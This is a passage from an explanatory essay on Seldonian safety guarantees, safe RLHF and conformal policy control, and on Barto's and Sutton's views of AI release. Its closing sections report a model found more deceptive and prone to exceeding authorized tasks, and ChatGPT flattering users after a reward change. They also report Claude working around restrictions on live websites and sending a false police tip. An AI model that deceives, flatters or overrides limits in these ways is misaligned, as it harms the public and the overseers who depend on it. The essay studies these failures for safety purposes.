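However, the patient spent more time with high blood sugar because no constraint covered it. When the researchers constrained high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in every trial. They checked all 27 options and confirmed that each would have broken the constraint or lowered the expected reward.

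The guarantee in this experiment was relative to the doctor's starting range, which included dangerous settings. The patient also used random settings from that range while the algorithm collected data. The researchers describe the experiment as a proof of principle, and according to Stanford News they were not ready to test the algorithm on real people.

### Limits of the guarantee

Thomas and colleagues say from the start that their framework doesn't give machines morality or human-like values and doesn't prevent harm that the user never considered.

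It also requires a harm that someone can measure. The researchers reply that users often need only recognize a bad outcome. A doctor could mark whether each day in a patient's record included hypoglycemia, and the algorithm would work from those labels. This is a good answer when the record shows the harm, but not when the harm appears years later or affects people outside the data. A 2022 paper, listed as follow-up work in UMass Amherst's *AI Safety Research*, addresses part of this problem. It provides guarantees about long-term effects on fairness when nobody knows in advance how predictions lead to those effects.

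The guarantee depends on the test data resembling the situations the system will meet in use. A university that starts admitting students from other regions could lose the guarantee without noticing. The group has published methods for populations whose makeup changes and for environments that change over time, so this limit applies more to the original algorithms than to the whole framework.

An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" would satisfy every constraint, so the guarantee alone doesn't make an algorithm useful. The researchers recommend keeping the existing system when the algorithm finds no solution, as the doctor would keep the old insulin settings. They concede that the framework may not be viable without an acceptable fallback. They reject the argument that a shortage of data justifies using a method with no guarantee.

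### Language models and other recent work

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the approach to language models. Thomas was one of the two senior researchers. Ordinary RLHF usually trains one reward model for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so improving one can worsen the other. The new method trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model that scores how harmful an answer is. It then makes the language model as helpful as possible while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the average cost below a limit. Finally, it runs a safety test on held-out prompts and returns the language model only if the upper bound on the average cost is within the limit.

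In 30 trials with a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, and δ = 0.1, the method never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 safe results in a row would occur only about 4% of the time. This supports the guarantee, although the trials drew on overlapping data. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show the test rejecting an unsafe model.

The researchers also compared their method with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits average cost but offers no guarantee. They tried five cost limits on a model with 3 billion parameters. Their method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. However, they ran only one trial at each limit. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged their method's answers less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties.

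The guarantee covers the cost model's average score. If the cost model scores a kind of answer wrongly, the safety test will be wrong about it too, and many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones. The proof also assumes that people send the same kinds of prompts after release as before, which is a serious gap for a public chatbot. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. The proof also relies on the t-test's assumption of a bell curve, so the method is quasi-Seldonian by the standards of the *Science* paper. Hoeffding's inequality could replace the t-test if the costs stay within a known range.

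A Seldonian safety test can only accept or reject a candidate. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) developed a method that can instead keep a new policy partway between an old, safe policy and the new policy's unrestricted behavior. It limits how much more likely the new policy can make any action than the safe policy does. If the safe policy gives a certain answer 1% of the time and the new one would give it 20% of the time, a limit of 5 holds it to about 5%. The method sets this limit using data from the safe policy. It needs no access to the new policy's training, so a company could apply it to a model that someone else had trained. It guarantees that the expected amount of harm stays below a chosen level, but unlike a Seldonian test, it doesn't bound the probability of returning a bad policy. Prinster and colleagues tested it on tasks including medical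 question answering and the design of biological molecules. In the molecule task, moderate limits improved the results because the system tried fewer designs that could not work. The method also assumes that the environment stays the same.

### Barto's share of the work

According to the contribution note in the *Science* paper, Thomas conceived the idea and Barto provided "early guidance". Thomas and Emma Brunskill of Stanford worked out the formal framework. The note credits the experiments and data analysis to the five authors other than Barto, and the writing and editing to all six. Barto also co-wrote the 2017 version with three others. It had the same framework and the same two exclusions but no classification experiment. He did not co-write the language model study.

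## Essays and interviews: Barto on releasing AI, compared with Sutton

Barto published his fullest argument about safety under his own name in 2019, six years before the Turing Award, in the "Challenges" part of his essay on forty years of reinforcement learning. The essay is therefore the best guide to what he meant in his 2025 press interviews, which are much shorter and which many readers know only through summaries.

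### The safety argument of the 2019 essay

Barto warns that any method that relies on optimization can produce unexpected results, because it looks for whatever scores highest, which may be something the designer never considered. In the myth, King Midas got the golden touch he wanted, and then his food and his daughter turned to gold. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, made the same point in 1964 with "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story about a charm that grants wishes in ways its owner regrets. Barto also cites Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom calls the problem "perverse instantiation", although Barto describes the book as a "broadside".

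An elevator controller could go wrong in this way. Suppose that when a passenger steps into the car, the program subtracts the seconds they waited from the controller's reward. The controller could then learn never to stop at the tenth floor, because it loses no reward for passengers who never board.

Such a mistake hurts nobody in a simulator, and Barto notes that the best-known applications up to 2019 had learned there. He sets stricter conditions for an agent that learns in the physical world. What it learns must match its designer's intentions, and it must not harm itself or its surroundings, including people, during learning or afterward. He considers safety just as critical when developers train an agent in simulation and then use it in the physical world. He exempts only settings such as games, where the worst possible outcome is tolerable.

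Barto writes that developers of reinforcement learning "have an obligation to adapt and extend best practices" from older technologies, but he doesn't conclude that they should stop. Engineers and architects have used optimization for hundreds of years, mostly to good effect, and control engineers have always had to deal with automatic controllers whose failure could be catastrophic. He ends the essay hoping that reinforcement learning will improve the quality, fairness and sustainability of life, "provided its risks can be successfully managed".

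The warning about optimization is well founded. Barto illustrates it with stories, but he could have used the agents in his own simulations that drank when they should have eaten. His remedy is incomplete, because he doesn't say which practices developers should adopt, and some may not carry over from control engineering. Control engineers can often use a mathematical model of a machine to work out how a controller will behave. Nobody has such a model of the millions of people who type questions into a chatbot. The Seldonian safety test, which he and his colleagues published later that year, is a partial substitute.

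### Barto's interviews

The Financial Times interviewed both laureates for a story published on 5 March 2025, the day of the award. Weatherbed reports in *Latest Turing Award winners again warn of AI dangers* that Barto told the newspaper that giving software to millions of people "without safeguards is not good engineering practice". He added that engineers had developed ways to limit the harm technology does, and that he didn't see AI companies using them. Barto was applying the argument of the 2019 essay to companies, so this was not a sudden reaction to the success of chatbots.

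He also said the companies were "motivated by business incentives". According to heise's *Turing Award winners warn against current AI developments*, he disagreed with the motive of building huge data centers and then charging people to use the software.

The most widely repeated remark compares what the companies are doing to building a bridge and testing it by letting people use it. Reports differ on who made the comparison. Weatherbed credits both men, as does TechSpot's *Reinforcement learning pioneers harshly criticize the "unsafe" state of AI development*. Heise and Slashdot's *Turing Award Winners Sound Alarm on Hasty AI Deployment* (2025) credit Barto alone, and both attach it to his sentence about safeguards. It is most likely Barto's, especially since Sutton was telling other reporters that worries about AI were exaggerated. TechSpot also says both men dismissed ChatGPT as merely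 a money-making machine, which is much harsher than anything the other outlets quote.

The number of users matters to Barto's argument because small tests miss rare failures. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of including a case, whereas ten million conversations a day would include about 100. Testers would need roughly 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. This supports Barto's demand for serious testing, but the bridge comparison is imperfect. Engineers can calculate the heaviest load a bridge will carry and test it with loaded trucks, while no test covers everything people might ask a chatbot. Developers will always discover some failures in use, which is a reason to release a system to a small group first.

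On the same day, Axios reported that both laureates considered current fears about AI overblown, while accepting that highly intelligent systems could cause upheaval. This can be reconciled with the Financial Times interview, despite the apparent conflict, because a person can object to how companies release products without expecting a catastrophe. What Barto told Axios fits this reading, since he saw "a lot of opportunity" for AI to improve society, "assuming sufficient caution is taken".

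The Associated Press reported from a third joint interview that Sutton dismissed concerns about a threat to humanity as overblown and that Barto disagreed, according to Inquirer's *AI pioneers win computer science's top prize* (2025). "You have to be cognizant of potential unexpected consequences", Barto said. This paraphrase contradicts another reporter's, but Barto's quoted words are consistent. He expects AI to do good if people are careful, and he won't rule out serious harm. The quotations don't show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

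Barto was more specific with IBM after the award. He told Brodsky that alignment, the problem of making AI act according to human values, is "non-trivial". He hopes that reinforcement learning can direct an AI toward its users' values, but said, "I don't have a prescription for it". He wants designers to specify reward functions carefully, and he is interested in agents that respond to several reward signals, as different parts of the brain probably do. Chittepu and colleagues similarly scored helpfulness and harm separately. Somebody still has to decide what the agent should do when the signals conflict, and a badly chosen trade-off could be as harmful as a badly chosen single reward.

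He also told Brodsky that he doesn't "see the utility of making human-level intelligence a goal". He distinguishes this goal from trying to understand how human intelligence works, which was the purpose of much of his own research. Brodsky presents him as doubting that human-level AI is either likely or desirable, but the quotation is only about whether it is desirable.

In September 2025 Barto told the University of Michigan that reinforcement learning systems can learn unexpected things, some of them negative, and that people should "use caution". In January he and Sutton were guests on ACM ByteCast's *Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton* (2026). China.org.cn's *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* (2026) reports that in June he spoke by video to a conference in Beijing and predicted that reinforcement learning would be central to truly autonomous, self-improving AI. The article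 mentions no warning, but it covers his talk in only three short paragraphs and may well have left one out.

### Sutton on fear, control and language models

Sutton is much more enthusiastic about where the technology may lead. He told Axios that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with the full range of human abilities) is a chance to bring new "minds" into the world without biological evolution, and called this "a pivotal moment for our planet". In the Associated Press interview he welcomed a future with beings more intelligent than today's humans, while Barto described himself as a Luddite. In May 2026 Sutton lectured at MIT on an architecture that he believes could make superintelligence possible, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

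Sutton dislikes the term "AI safety". In BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers "out of line"*, an interview from March 2025, he said his greatest fear was that AI would become a scapegoat for the world's problems. He also said he wouldn't work on military AI. He worried about people believing false answers from chatbots, but blamed this on "people being gullible" and not on the technology.

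Sutton and Barto differ here on who is responsible. With his bridge comparison, Barto places the duty on the builder, and the Seldonian framework likewise makes designers responsible for preventing misbehavior without relying on users' expertise. Barto has the better case, because a company can predict that some people will believe a fluent false answer. For example, a patient who asks about a drug dose may have no way to check the reply.

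Sutton's main political argument is against concentrated power. In June 2025 he said that many calls for safety "are really calls for centralised control" (NUS News, *Experience beats knowledge*). He thinks such control would hold back cooperation, which he regards as the source of everything good in the world. According to BTA's *2024 Turing Award Winner Sutton* (2025), he argued that September that dystopia follows whenever one entity gains dominant control, and that it was too early to regulate AGI. In July 2026 he told Jin (2026), in a Chinese-language interview for Yicai, that making advanced knowledge more transparent can reduce the risk of misuse.

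The argument is somewhat persuasive against a single authority that decides who may build AI. It doesn't address Barto's complaint, because a company can test its products properly without a central authority. A handful of companies with enormous data centers also hold a good deal of power, so Sutton's principle gives him a reason to share Barto's unease about them. Openness also has risks, since people who want to misuse published methods can read them.

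Both men explain other people's behavior by their interests. Barto attributes hasty releases to profit, and Sutton said in Shanghai that people and organizations who benefit from fear of AI stoke it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). An interest can make a claim suspect without making it false, and this caution now applies to Sutton too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to start his own laboratory. The new company, Oak Lab, aims to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, and Sutton told Jin in July that he was raising money for it. He therefore has a commercial stake in the claim that language models are not enough, although he held that view before he founded the company.

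Sutton argues that language models imitate people and have no goals of their own. In Communications of the ACM, he also says they can tell true from false only by what humans have told them. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, the host summarizes Sutton's view that the models can't learn on the job, however large they become, and that an agent that learned continuously would make them obsolete. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, Sutton called current AI weak and unreliable but very useful, according to the Chinese news service Phoenix Technology (2026). In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, from August 2026, he estimated that language models make up about a quarter of intelligence.

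Sutton's criticism is strongest for models after release, because most language models don't learn from the consequences of their answers. It is weaker for training, because RLHF and training on checkable problems both provide the reward signal that he said in Shanghai language models lack. He accepts elsewhere that developers use these methods. One of his examples of learning from experience, Google DeepMind's mathematics program AlphaProof, started from a pretrained language model.

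The continuous learning that Sutton wants would make Barto's demand harder to meet. A bridge stays the same after it passes a load test, but an agent that learns in use may behave differently a day after its test. Sutton's nonprofit institute and a Chinese company are working on part of the problem by building robots that can survive months of trial and error. That work protects the robot, while Barto's 2019 condition also covers the people around it.

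Barto and Sutton still agree on a good deal. Both expect reinforcement learning to play a role in AGI, according to Communications of the ACM, and both expect AI to benefit the world. Neither likes the way companies talk about AGI. Sutton called their story "hype", and Barto sees no use in AGI as a goal. Public money paid for the two men's early work. According to Slashdot, both criticized President Trump's proposed cuts to research funding, which Barto called "wrong and a tragedy".

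### Barto's charge and company practice

The remarks these outlets quote are good evidence of Barto's opinion, and the 2019 essay shows that he had held it for years. But he names no company, product or missing test in those remarks, so they are poor evidence of what companies do.

Taken literally, the phrase "without safeguards" was wrong about some leading companies. In February 2025, shortly before the award, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's safety tests) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI published one for GPT-4.5. The tests covered harmful answers and dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. Both companies had also trained their models to refuse certain requests.

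Barto's comparison with established engineering is more convincing. A bridge builder has to meet standards that other people set, while the AI companies mostly chose their own tests and decided what counted as a pass and whether to release.

Within two months, OpenAI provided an example of what Barto had described. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI went ahead. It withdrew the update within days. The reward function had measured approval instead of helpfulness,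 and the public discovered the fault. OpenAI had tested the update before release but trusted the wrong results.

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. A company following Barto's advice would also test a product first and hold it back if it failed. The decision counts against the idea that business incentives always override safety concerns, although avoiding a public failure is also a business incentive. However, OpenAI set the standard and judged the result itself.

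Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes a problem with testing itself. During evaluations and internal use, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. The police marked the tip as spam and later called the two months it took to detect and report the incident unacceptable. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

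This is close to the danger Barto raised in 2019, when he wrote that an agent must not harm the people around it even before its training is finished. Testing before release protects the public only if the test stays separate from them. Anthropic did investigate the incidents and report them publicly, as engineers in older fields do after an accident.

Outside scrutiny has grown as well. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI described its agreements with four organizations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information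 and ask for delays. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners act for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, while the evaluators' main power is to publish what they find.
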